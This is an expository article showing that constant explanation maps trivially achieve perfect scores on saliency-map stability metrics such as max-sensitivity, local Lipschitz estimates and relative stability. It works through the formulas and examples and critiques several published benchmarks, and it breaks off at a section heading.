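# Constant explanation maps as trivial baselines in stability tests

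## Explanation maps and the demand that they be stable

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, is a list or image of scores, one for each feature of an input, meant to show how much each feature contributed to a machine-learning model's output. When the input is a photograph, the features are usually its pixels, and the map is a heat map laid over the picture. Researchers have many ways of producing these maps, and the results often disagree, so they need a way to grade them. One popular criterion is stability, which researchers test by altering the input slightly and measuring how much the map changes. The less it changes, the better the grade. A procedure that returns the same map for every input therefore gets the best possible grade, even if it doesn't use the model at all.

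### Class scores and the maps made from them

Most of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image x and assign it to one of a fixed list of classes. The network computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Many explanation methods start from the raw score rather than the probability because, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, the probability of a class can rise merely when the scores of the other classes fall.

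An explainer E is a procedure that takes a model and an input x and returns a map E(x). Five explainers come up repeatedly.

The gradient map is the oldest of the five. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The size of a weight therefore measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, and their absolute values make up the map.

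*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) showed that the derivatives in a gradient map can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person. To reduce this instability, the method averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Integrated Gradients addresses another weakness of plain gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with a model that has a single input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at an input of 2 is zero even though the input changed the output. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference image, usually a black one, to the real image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average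 by the change in that pixel's value. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid's cells, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network, and must be enlarged to overlay the image.

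LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches and record the model's output each time. They then fit a linear model to these results, giving more weight to altered images that are closer to the original, and use its coefficients as the patches' scores.

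### Where the demand came from

Smilkov and colleagues treated the swings mainly as visual noise to clean up. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017; published at AAAI in 2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, treated them as a problem of trust. They imagined a classifier that labels a pathology image malignant, with a map that highlights one section of the tissue. A clinician examines that section and may take the biopsy there. Now suppose a second image looks identical to the first and is also labeled malignant, but its map highlights a completely different section. The diagnosis is the same, but the clinician no longer knows where to look, and someone able to tamper with the image could control which section the map highlights.

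Their test used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, that a network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They compared three explainers: the gradient map, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network. In the mildest condition, they moved every pixel value up or down by 8, choosing the direction at random. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after was below 30% for all three explainers. Deliberately chosen perturbations, made in up to 300 small steps, changed the maps far more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

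The 30% figure probably overstates what a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues remark in their appendix that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mostly disturbed local areas, to which a count of the top 1,000 pixels is very sensitive. This does not apply to the deliberate attacks, which displaced most of the map.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) stated the general principle that similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations. They argued that an explanation valid at one point should stay roughly the same in the immediate neighbourhood of that point. They also argued that anyone who uses an explanation as a simple stand-in for the model, to predict what it will do with nearby inputs, needs the explanation to hold for those inputs too. They proposed numerical scores for this stability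 and applied them to seven explainers, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient map. When they added a little noise to handwritten digits, the classifier's probability barely moved, but the maps changed considerably, LIME's most of all.

They also searched for the worst nearby version of a photograph of a bull mastiff. A ResNet gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the altered copy, yet the two gradient maps were strikingly different. This result comes from a single picture and a deliberate search. The search took too much computation to repeat across a whole set of large images, so the example shows that such jumps happen but not how often.

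Later papers adopted the principle. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) calls insensitivity to minor perturbations crucial for every explanation method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that users assume an explanation for one input carries over to inputs they regard as similar, and that they may act wrongly if it does not. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example of instability, in which two runs of LIME on the same image produced different maps because LIME picks at random which patches to grey out.

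Nielsen and colleagues require an explanation map to remain stable when a small change to the image doesn't affect the decision, and to change significantly when an imperceptible change flips the decision. A score computed only from how much the map changes doesn't account for the second condition.

### Stable and faithful are different things

Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model computes from the input. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for a local version, in which the explanation must correspond to how the model behaves near the input being explained. A faithfulness check has to compare a map with the model, while a stability check can compare one map with another without referring to the model.

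A map can be faithful without being stable, as Ghorbani and colleagues concede about their own result. The gradient map is meant to measure how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it did so correctly both before and after the perturbation, which changed the sensitivity itself. They show that if the image changes by a small amount δ, the gradient map changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a measure of how sharply the score curves. In deep networks the score curves sharply, and because the input has very many pixels, tiny changes to each one, all chosen to push the same way, add up to a large change in the map. Smilkov and colleagues likewise left open the possibility that the speckled pixels in a noisy map really are central to the network's decision.

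Some instability, though, does not come from the model. The difference between LIME's two explanations of one image cannot come from curvature, since neither the image nor the network changed between runs. A stability score penalises an explainer both for its own randomness and for accurately describing a jagged model, without separating the two.

Whether the second penalty is deserved depends on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe a classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, which matters for some images and not for others. Someone debugging the classifier would probably want the noise in the map, while someone hoping to learn about the phenomenon behind the data wants the features that the model uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the explainer may even have to be more stable than the model itself for the second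 purpose. They doubt that there is an absolute answer.

The linear model is at the other extreme. Its H is zero, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that its gradient map does not depend on the input. A constant map is therefore correct for a linear model, but the same map would generally be wrong as an explanation of a deep network, even though it would be just as stable.

Subhash and colleagues found that papers can use different names for the same property, such as robustness, stability or even fidelity, and the same name for quantities that differ mathematically. "Sensitivity" is especially easy to misread. In the stability literature it usually means how much a map changes under small perturbations, so lower is better. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for an axiom that a good explainer must satisfy: if an input and its reference image differ in one feature and the model's predictions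 differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

### No answer key

All this would matter less if researchers could compare a map with the correct one. They more or less can for a linear model, because they can read its weights, but for a deep network there is usually no correct map to consult. As Sundararajan and colleagues explain, when a map highlights something strange, the model may be relying on something strange or the explainer may be at fault, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

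They considered the obvious substitutes for ground truth. One is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the model's output drops. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output could drop for that reason alone. Another is to have people draw boxes around the objects and measure how much of the map falls inside. Their counterexample is a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the pixels of the leaf also score highly. The leaf may well be part of the network's evidence, in which case a map that correctly includes it would score lower. They gave up on empirical tests and derived their method from axioms instead. Smilkov and colleagues, who also found no ground truth, judged their maps by eye.

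Most of the field has settled for proxies. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 of them, in four families. Faithfulness metrics alter pixels and track the output. Robustness metrics measure stability. Complexity metrics reward concise maps, and randomisation tests check that the map changes when someone scrambles the model's weights or switches the class to explain. Stability has an obvious attraction in this company, since it requires no boxes, no deleted pixels and no opinion about the right answer, only further runs of the explainer on slightly altered inputs. (The runs can still be slow: one explainer took about 22 hours on one stability metric, with five jobs in parallel.)

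Stassin and colleagues found no significant correlation between metrics from different families across two networks and 2,000 ImageNet images. They compared only twelve explanation methods, so they could have missed a modest relationship. Still, their result gives no reason to expect a stable explainer to be faithful.

### Constant, uniform, baseline, dummy

An explanation map is constant if the explainer returns the same map for every input, even if that map has a detailed pattern, such as a drawing of a cat. A uniform map has the same value at every pixel. An explainer that returned plain light grey for one photograph and plain dark grey for the next would produce uniform maps that are not constant. A near-constant map varies from input to input, but far less than the model's behaviour does. Noise drawn from a "uniform distribution" is not a uniform map, because its values vary from pixel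 to pixel.

"Baseline" has two unrelated meanings. It can mean the black reference image in Integrated Gradients or the value that replaces a removed pixel in faithfulness metrics. Stassin and colleagues tried black, white, random and uniform replacements and found that the choice significantly affected the scores. "Baseline" can also mean a weak competitor that a new method is supposed to beat. "Fill-in value" is a clearer name for the first meaning, and "dummy method" is clearer for the second when the competitor is known to be uninformative about the model.

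Stassin and colleagues tested three dummy methods alongside nine real explainers to see whether the metrics would rank the dummies below the real ones. The first is a fixed map, a bright blob in the centre of the frame that fades towards the edges. The second is random noise, with a value drawn independently for each pixel. The third is a Sobel filter, a classical edge detector that uses the image but not the network.

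The blob is the one that causes trouble for stability, because it doesn't depend on the network or the image. With it, the clinician in the pathology example would no longer see shifting highlights, since any two images get identical maps, whether they are nearly identical or have nothing in common. *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023) reports that trivial methods defeated a published metric, one of the two stability scores it tested.

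## Why a map that never changes gets a perfect stability score

Nearly every stability score starts by subtracting the map for one input from the map for a slightly altered copy of that input. With a constant map, the difference is always zero. Some scores then divide this difference by another quantity, but zero divided by any positive number is still zero.

Let x be the original input, x′ an altered copy and f the model, and treat the map E(x) as a list of numbers. Double bars, as in ‖E(x)‖, denote a norm, which is a number that measures the size of a list. The most familiar norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a constant map, E(x) = c for every x, where c is a fixed list.

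### Scores that measure only the change in the map

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map that a small change in the input can cause:

max-sensitivity at x = the maximum of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The radius r sets how far x′ may lie from x. Testing every x′ is impossible, so Yeh and colleagues made 50 randomly altered copies of each image, changing no pixel by more than 0.1, and kept the largest difference they found. This can underestimate the true maximum but never overestimate it.

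*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a maximum of this kind and also an average:

average sensitivity at x = the average of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over copies x′ drawn at random from around x

In the paper, the user can choose how to measure the distance between two maps, and commonly uses the norm of their difference. The maximum describes the worst case, and the average the typical case.

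If E(x) = c, every term in both measures becomes ‖c − c‖, which is 0, so the maximum and the average are 0 whatever the radius or number of copies. These settings do matter for other explainers, which could get a different score from each of the following set-ups. Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, defaults to 10 copies within a radius of 0.02. Quantus, the evaluation toolkit introduced in *Quantus* (2022), defaults to 200 copies and a noise setting of 0.2. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used Quantus with 20 copies and noise between 0.01 and 0.05.

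### Dividing by the change in the input

A map that shifts a lot after a tiny change in the input seems worse than one that shifts equally far after a larger change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore divided one change by the other. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = the maximum of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ within distance r of x, other than x itself

The name "Lipschitz" comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Adding random noise to categorical data doesn't make sense, so another version compares x only with real test examples that lie nearby. This version was used on about 600 test examples from COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records.

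For a constant map the numerator is 0 in both versions, so L(x) = 0.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately kept the score local because they saw no reason to expect uniform explanations for inputs that are far apart. A constant map gives even those inputs the same explanation, but the formula compares only close neighbours. Widening the neighbourhood would not expose the problem, since the maps would still be identical and the ratio would still be 0.

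Yeh and colleagues show that max-sensitivity is never larger than r times the Lipschitz estimate. They preferred max-sensitivity because the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of a single ReLU is 0 just below zero and 1 just above it. Between inputs of −0.001 and 0.001, the gradient map changes by 1 and the input by 0.002, a ratio of 500. Closer pairs give even larger ratios, although the map never changes by more than 1.

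Whether a Lipschitz estimate of 0 is ideal depends on how the estimate is interpreted. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is universally desirable, and they use the estimate only to compare explainers with each other. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) also says that there is no universal target, but then treats lower values as more robust, which gives a constant map the best possible score. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) says instead that the ratio should be close to 1. A constant map would miss that target, but an explainer that returned the input as its map would hit it exactly for every pair, also without using the model. Multiplying every map by 10 also multiplies the ratio by 10, so a value of 1 has no special meaning unless the scale of the maps is fixed.

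### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal and colleagues had a more serious objection to the Lipschitz estimate. It takes for granted that the model behaves the same way on x and x′. Two inputs can be close together and get the same label while the network reaches that label by different internal routes, and then the map arguably should change. They proposed three scores that take the maximum over nearby x′ with the same predicted class as x. The simplest, relative input stability, still compares the map with the input:

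relative input stability at x = the maximum of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The divisions inside the double bars are done entry by entry, so the numerator measures the percentage change in each feature's score and the denominator measures the percentage change in each feature. The small positive number ε keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

The other two scores keep the numerator but replace the change in input in the denominator with a change in the model's internal representation or output. Relative representation stability uses the percentage change in the network's internal representation, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. Relative output stability uses ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h(x) is the model's raw score before it assigns a class. In all three, a higher number means a less stable explainer.

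For a constant map with no zero entries, the numerator is ‖(c − c) / c‖ = 0. The denominator is at least ε, so all three scores are 0.

Including the model in these scores makes no difference to a constant map, because they use the model's behaviour only to reduce the penalty for changes in the map. If the model's output changes a lot between x and x′, the denominator grows, and a map that also changed is penalised less. But no term in the formula adds a penalty when the output changes and the map does not. Even if the output jumps from 2 to 200 inside the neighbourhood, the constant map's score stays at 0.

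The seven methods Agarwal and colleagues tested included randomly assigned importance scores as a control, but no constant map. Random scores change from one run to the next, so this control doesn't test how the metrics treat an uninformative explainer that never changes.

### The general result

All of these scores follow one pattern. Each uses a measure d(a, b) of the difference between two maps, which is never negative and equals 0 when the maps are identical. For each pair of inputs x and x′, the score divides d(E(x), E(x′)) by a positive number w, which may depend on the inputs, the model's hidden layers or its outputs. It then summarises the results with a maximum, a mean, a median or any other function that returns 0 for a list of zeros and never returns a negative number for a list of non-negative ones.

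For a constant map c, every d(c, c) is 0, so every ratio is 0 and so is the summary. Nothing in the calculation is negative, so 0 is the lowest and best possible score.

The argument holds for any constant map c and any model f. A drawing of a cat gets the same perfect stability score as a bright blob in the centre, whether the network is trained or has random weights.

Explainers other than the constant map can also score 0, because a score of 0 at x requires only that the map stay the same within the neighbourhood the test covers. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece. If the radius is small enough to stay inside one piece, the gradient map also scores 0, and it accurately describes the network's local slope. A perfect score therefore can't distinguish an explainer that is correctly constant near x from one that gives no information about the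 network.

Subhash and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which describe the whole model and so do not vary with the input x. They conclude that robustness is not an issue for global explanations. A constant map has the form of a global explanation, but it gets its perfect score on a test meant for local ones.

### What the papers themselves say

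Yeh and colleagues call the optimal explanation for sensitivity "a vacuous constant explanation" in their abstract, and in the introduction they extend the point to all related variants of the measure. Later they describe the explainer with the lowest sensitivity as one that outputs a possibly nonsensical constant for every input. They therefore treat sensitivity as a partial measure and pair it with infidelity, a score that compares the map with the model's behaviour. In their view, the useful question is how to lower an explainer's sensitivity without lowering it too far.

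They also worry that if an explainer is sensitive because the model is, reducing the explainer's sensitivity could make it less faithful and move it towards the constant map.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reaches the same conclusion with a different kind of explanation. Its explainer returns a set of relevant features rather than a score for each one, and the sensitivity is 0 if the set stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. The paper warns that "a meaningless constant explanation could always achieve 0 sensitivity" and that nobody should judge an explanation by sensitivity alone. The warning also helps the paper's case for its new method, Greedy-AS, which was relatively sensitive in a test on handwritten digits. The paper suggests that this is probably because Greedy-AS is meant to follow the decision boundary of a classifier that is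 itself sensitive. That is plausible, but a sensitivity score alone can't confirm it.

These scores are still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, says that infidelity and max-sensitivity have become standard. Pereira and colleagues applied average and max-sensitivity to explanations across 32 datasets and read lower values as more robust. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, make robustness one of four criteria for explanations of document-reading models. Both benchmarks also measure faithfulness, so neither would rank a constant map best on stability alone, but a reader who looks only at the stability column would miss that check.

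### A worked example

A correct map can score worse on stability than an empty one even when the model has only two inputs. One example is f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2, with the maps compared at the inputs (1, 2) and (1.1, 2).

The gradient of this function is (x2, x1), the input with its two entries swapped. At (1, 2) the gradient map is (2, 1), which correctly indicates that the output responds twice as strongly to x1 as to x2. Raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, while raising x2 by 0.1 adds 0.1.

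At (1.1, 2) the gradient map is (2, 1.1). The score for x2 has gone up because x2 now matters slightly more, and raising it by 0.1 adds 0.11 to the output. The map and the input both changed by 0.1, so the Lipschitz ratio is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The ratio is 1 for every pair of inputs, because swapping the entries in both lists doesn't change the distance between them. For the same reason, the max-sensitivity is r everywhere.

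The constant map (0.5, 0.5) gives both features equal importance, which is wrong at both inputs and would be badly wrong at (1, 50), where the gradient map is (50, 1). Yet its Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity are both 0. The gradient map scores worse because it changes as the model's sensitivity to each feature changes.

The relative scores give the same ranking. One entry of the gradient map and one entry of the input each rose by 10%, so relative input stability for this pair is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The output rose from 2 to 2.2, so relative output stability is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Both scores are 0 for the constant map.

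### Shrinking the map

An explainer that isn't constant can also get better stability scores if its outputs are scaled down. Dividing all its feature scores by 1,000 lowers max-sensitivity, average sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate by the same factor. The features keep their order and proportions, and a heat map looks the same once the colour scale adjusts. As the divisor grows, every map approaches all zeros, which is a constant map.

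The usual remedy is to put all maps on a common scale first. Yeh and colleagues scaled each map to a norm of 1 before computing its sensitivity. Two such maps can differ by at most 2, and two maps with non-negative scores and no features in common differ by about 1.41. On this scale, the plain gradient map had a max-sensitivity of 0.86 on handwritten digits, and the lowest score in that comparison was 0.22. Another toolkit, attribench, divides each map by its largest absolute entry. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes, also because different methods produce scores of very different sizes.

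The rescaling is optional in Quantus. It is off by default in the code for both average sensitivity and max-sensitivity, although the setting's description says it is on. A user who keeps the defaults and expects the normalised scores that Yeh and colleagues reported could end up comparing explainers partly by the size of their attribution values.

Rescaling leaves another way through. Instead of shrinking the scores, add a large number to all of them. The gradient maps in the example become (1002, 1001) and (1002, 1001.1), which differ by the same 0.1 as before. After scaling to a norm of 1, though, the difference almost disappears, because the added 1,000 dominates both maps. These are the results for the pair (1, 2) and (1.1, 2):

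| Score for this pair | Gradient map | Gradient map ÷ 1,000 | Gradient map + 1,000 | Constant map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two maps | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance after scaling to a norm of 1 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Relative input stability | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Relative output stability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Each score that resists shrinking is open to the added offset, and the other way round. The constant map gets 0 in every row.

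### Similarity scores and undefined values

Some researchers measure how similar two maps are instead of how far apart they are, so higher scores are better and 1 is usually the best. Quantus offers several such measures. Pearson correlation checks whether two maps rise and fall together from pixel to pixel, and rank correlation does the same using only the order of the pixels. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the maps as vectors. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness and pattern of small patches.

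A constant map with some pattern in it, such as the centred blob, scores a perfect 1 on all of them. Neither trick from the previous table affects correlations, since dividing by a positive number or adding an offset doesn't change them. But a map has to vary from pixel to pixel to have a correlation. The formula for Pearson correlation divides by the standard deviation of each map, which is 0 for a uniform map, so the result is 0 / 0, which is undefined. Rank correlation is undefined for the same reason, because all the pixels are tied.

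Cosine similarity divides by the norm of each map instead, so it is defined for a uniform map unless every entry is zero. SSIM is always defined because its formula, as given in Kornia's *Image quality* documentation, includes two small constants that keep the denominator above zero. Identical maps score 1 whatever they contain, because the numerator and denominator are equal.

| Measure | Patterned constant map | Uniform constant map, not zero | All-zero map |
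|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or rank correlation | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| SSIM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance after scaling to a norm of 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Relative stability scores | 0, if no entry is zero | 0 | undefined |

The relative scores are also undefined for some maps. Agarwal and colleagues use ε to keep the main denominator from being zero, but the numerator contains a division by E(x), and that division fails if any entry of the map is zero. Maps with many exact zeros are common, since Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so anyone who computes the score has to add a safeguard that the printed formula lacks.

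Software must return some value in these cases, and that value can reverse the test's result. The Quantus documentation for its correlation and cosine functions doesn't specify a value for uniform or all-zero maps. The rescaling function in attribench doesn't check whether the largest entry is zero, so it turns an all-zero map into NaN ("not a number", the result of computing 0 / 0). quanda, a toolkit for tracing predictions back to training examples, uses cosine similarity to compare a network's internal activations and replaces NaN with 0 by default. If a stability test adopted the same rule, two identical all-zero maps would get a similarity of 0, and an explainer with perfect stability by every plain distance would get one of the worst possible scores.

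Leaving the NaN in place also causes problems when scores are averaged. If one image's score is NaN, an ordinary average over all the images is NaN too. An average that skips missing values silently drops the affected images, so an explainer that returns a uniform map for some images would be scored only on the others. Quantus's average sensitivity metric also has an option to return NaN whenever the altered input changes the model's prediction. With that option on, a researcher who discards every NaN may be removing both degenerate maps and changed predictions, and can't tell from the final average how many there were of each.

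## Constant maps entered in published stability tests

In theory, no explainer can beat a constant map on a stability score. Software might score such a map differently because it adds rescaling steps, safeguards and rules for undefined values that the formulas leave out. Two research groups ran constant maps through such software, and the maps got the best scores. A third group tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity with random maps and maps it considered correct, and its results seem at first to contradict those of the other two.

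### A centred blob among real explainers

Stassin and colleagues scored the centred blob, the Sobel edge detector, random noise and their nine real explainers on all 14 metrics. Besides the ImageNet photographs, they used the first 2,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide. They took the metrics' code from Quantus and, to save computing time, used only ten altered copies of each image for the stability scores. They ranked the twelve methods on each metric for every image, then averaged the ranks.

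They expected random noise to rank low on stability, and expected the same of Sobel because disturbing an image creates new edges. Citing Yeh and colleagues, they expected the blob to rank first. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity gave the expected rankings, so the blob's first place counted in favour of the metrics.

Unlike max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate ranked Sobel among the best methods. Stassin and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the metric's purpose, so they recommend max-sensitivity or average sensitivity instead. The result may be less odd than they suggest, because a Sobel filter adds and subtracts neighbouring pixels with fixed weights. Before any rescaling, its output can therefore change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image. The gradient map of a ReLU network has no such limit. A score that divides the change in the map by the change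 in the image could properly favour Sobel, although this does not explain why max-sensitivity ranked it low.

Their verdicts on the two dummies are also hard to reconcile if the aim is to find good explanations. An edge map contains no more information about the network than a blob does, yet they counted a high rank as an error for the edge map and as correct for the blob. They were checking whether each metric measures movement. The blob ranks first on max-sensitivity, so someone choosing an explainer by that metric would choose it.

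Adding average sensitivity as a second metric would hardly help. The two metrics ranked the twelve methods identically for VGG-16 on ImageNet and almost identically for ResNet-50, with rank correlations (1 means the same order) of 0.91 on ImageNet and 0.88 on CIFAR-10.

The blob ranked low on other families of metrics. It ranked consistently low on complexity because it covers a large area. Both the blob and Sobel ranked low on the randomisation tests because neither uses the network. Random noise generally did well on those tests because it always changes, and Stassin and colleagues warn that a nondeterministic explainer can get misleadingly good scores on them.

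The faithfulness metrics were less dependable, and none ranked all three dummies low for every network and dataset. One version of monotonicity, which checks whether the class probability rises as pixels return in order of importance, ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset. Pixel flipping and selectivity, which remove the highest-scoring pixels or patches first, both gave random noise a good rank with ResNet-50. A researcher who adds a faithfulness score to catch constant maps therefore has to check that the chosen score catches them. The study did not include Yeh and colleagues' infidelity score.

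### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an index that turns instability into a number between 0 and 1. They first compute the drift, the average distance d between the original map and the maps after small, non-adversarial changes:

drift at x = the average of d(E(x), E(x′)) over altered versions x′

index at x = 1 / (1 + drift at x)

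A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 1 gives 0.5. The index has five versions, one for each kind of change: noise added to the input, a feature becoming nearly a copy of another, the model moving from one training checkpoint to the next, a shift in the population of inputs, and the passage of time. The temporal version, ERI-T, compares the map for each input in a sequence with the map for the next input, such as the next hour's readings.

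A constant map has zero drift in every version. Sengupta and colleagues entered one in a synthetic benchmark with two other dummy explainers and one real explainer, gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. They also measured usefulness as the R² of a linear model that uses the highest-scoring features. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average.

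| Explainer | Drift under noise | Drift under redundancy | Temporal drift | ERI-T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Mean attribution | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.2283 |
| Label only | not given | 0.0000 | 0.5870 | 0.6301 | 0.7283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.1363 | 0.1781 | 3.8741 | 0.2052 | 0.8686 |

The least useful explainers have the highest ERI-T. The explainers in the first two rows both appear to return constant maps. Judging by its name, mean attribution returns the average of the real maps for every input, so it can still indicate which features matter overall, and it has an R² of 0.2283. Yet its ERI-T is 1.0000, the same as that of a constant map with no information.

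The label-only explainer presumably has one map per label, which would explain why its map changes over time, but less than a real explanation map does. If the linear model predicts that same label, part of the explainer's R² of 0.7283 may come from maps that reveal the label.

The value of 0.2052 also does not show that gradient times input is unreliable, because ERI-T does not account for how far the input moved between two steps. Even for a linear model, whose gradient never changes, multiplying by the input makes the map change with every reading. Under small noise, the same explainer has a drift of 0.1363, which corresponds to an index of 0.88.

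The scale of the map values may also matter. Sengupta and colleagues list cosine distance for the temporal version, but cosine distance never exceeds 2, so an average of 3.8741 must come from another measure. If it was a plain distance between unscaled maps, dividing every map by ten would raise ERI-T from 0.21 to 0.72.

The appendix on this benchmark disagrees with the table in two places. It gives gradient times input a redundancy drift of 0.42, but the table gives 0.1781. This is probably a copying error, since another column in the same row contains 0.423. The appendix also describes the label-only index as near-maximal, but its value of 0.6301 is not close to the maximum. The printed ERI-T values all follow from the temporal drifts beside them.

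Sengupta and colleagues are open about the constant explainer. They call reliability necessary but not sufficient and recommend pairing the index with a test of usefulness or non-triviality. (Their appendix also denies that the index merely rewards constant explanations, though the example it uses is a constant explainer with the maximum score.) For some of their theorems they write non-triviality as a formula, in which f is the model and k a positive constant:

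d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ k · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ for all x′ near x

A constant map fails this condition wherever the model's output varies, because the left side is 0 and the right side is not. The condition has a drawback, since the paper proves that no explainer can both meet it and be stable at a point where the model's output jumps. The gradient map of a linear model also fails the condition, even though it is correct, because it stays fixed while the output changes. The paper uses this same map elsewhere to illustrate perfect stability. The condition is an assumption in the theorems and has no effect on the index.

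### A favoured method with zero drift

The method that does best in the paper's main comparison is MCIR, the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, from earlier work by the same team. It scores a feature by what it adds to its most closely correlated neighbours:

MCIR of a feature = A / (A + B)

Here A is the information the feature adds about the outcome once its neighbours are known, and B is the information that the feature and its neighbours contain together. A feature that exactly copies a neighbour adds nothing, so its score is 0.

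Sengupta and colleagues compared MCIR with other explainers on brain recordings, motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand, under noise, redundancy, time and model updates. MCIR has a drift of 0.0000 in all twelve cases. According to a footnote, the drift is "identically zero by construction", so the zeros follow from the definition and are not measurements.

Readers may therefore suspect that MCIR is itself a constant map. Sengupta and colleagues reply that its invariance is non-trivial, meaning that its maps depend on both the input and the model but resist changes that shouldn't matter, whereas a trivially invariant explainer ignores both. They add that MCIR serves as a reference point and that it scores high because its design matches the index's criteria.

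The zeros make that reply hard to accept. Temporal drift is an average of nonnegative distances, so it can be exactly 0 only if every distance is 0. MCIR's map must then have stayed the same throughout each sequence, or at least kept the same proportions if the distance was cosine. Likewise, zero drift between checkpoints means that the map did not change when the model did.

The formula doesn't contain the individual input x either, and Sengupta and colleagues call MCIR a global method in the appendix that introduces it. But they also describe ways for x to enter, such as using MCIR to reweight another explainer's map or estimating the information from data near x. Both could make the maps depend on the input, but the drift would then normally be small, not exactly zero. Their proof that MCIR is stable shows only that its drift shrinks to zero as the noise does.

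MCIR could still be an informative constant map, like the mean attribution. The four-row benchmark would have been a good test of this, but it does not include MCIR.

The rest of the comparison on real data is difficult to use because its columns are labeled "drift", but not all the entries can be drifts. Integrated Gradients has an entry of 0.9968 under noise on the brain recordings. A drift of that size would give an index of 0.50, but the appendix reports an index of about 0.997 for the same case. The temporal entry in the same row, 0.0236, does work as a drift. SHAP, an explainer based on game theory, has an entry of −0.2885, which is impossible because drift is an average distance and can't be negative.

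The paper is also inconsistent about mutual information and HSIC, two statistical measures of dependence. Sengupta and colleagues call the maps from both measures constant by definition, but also say that they computed a separate map around each input. In a test with known causes, the two measures scored 0.94 and 0.93 under noise, whereas a constant map would have scored 1.

### Random maps with a score near zero

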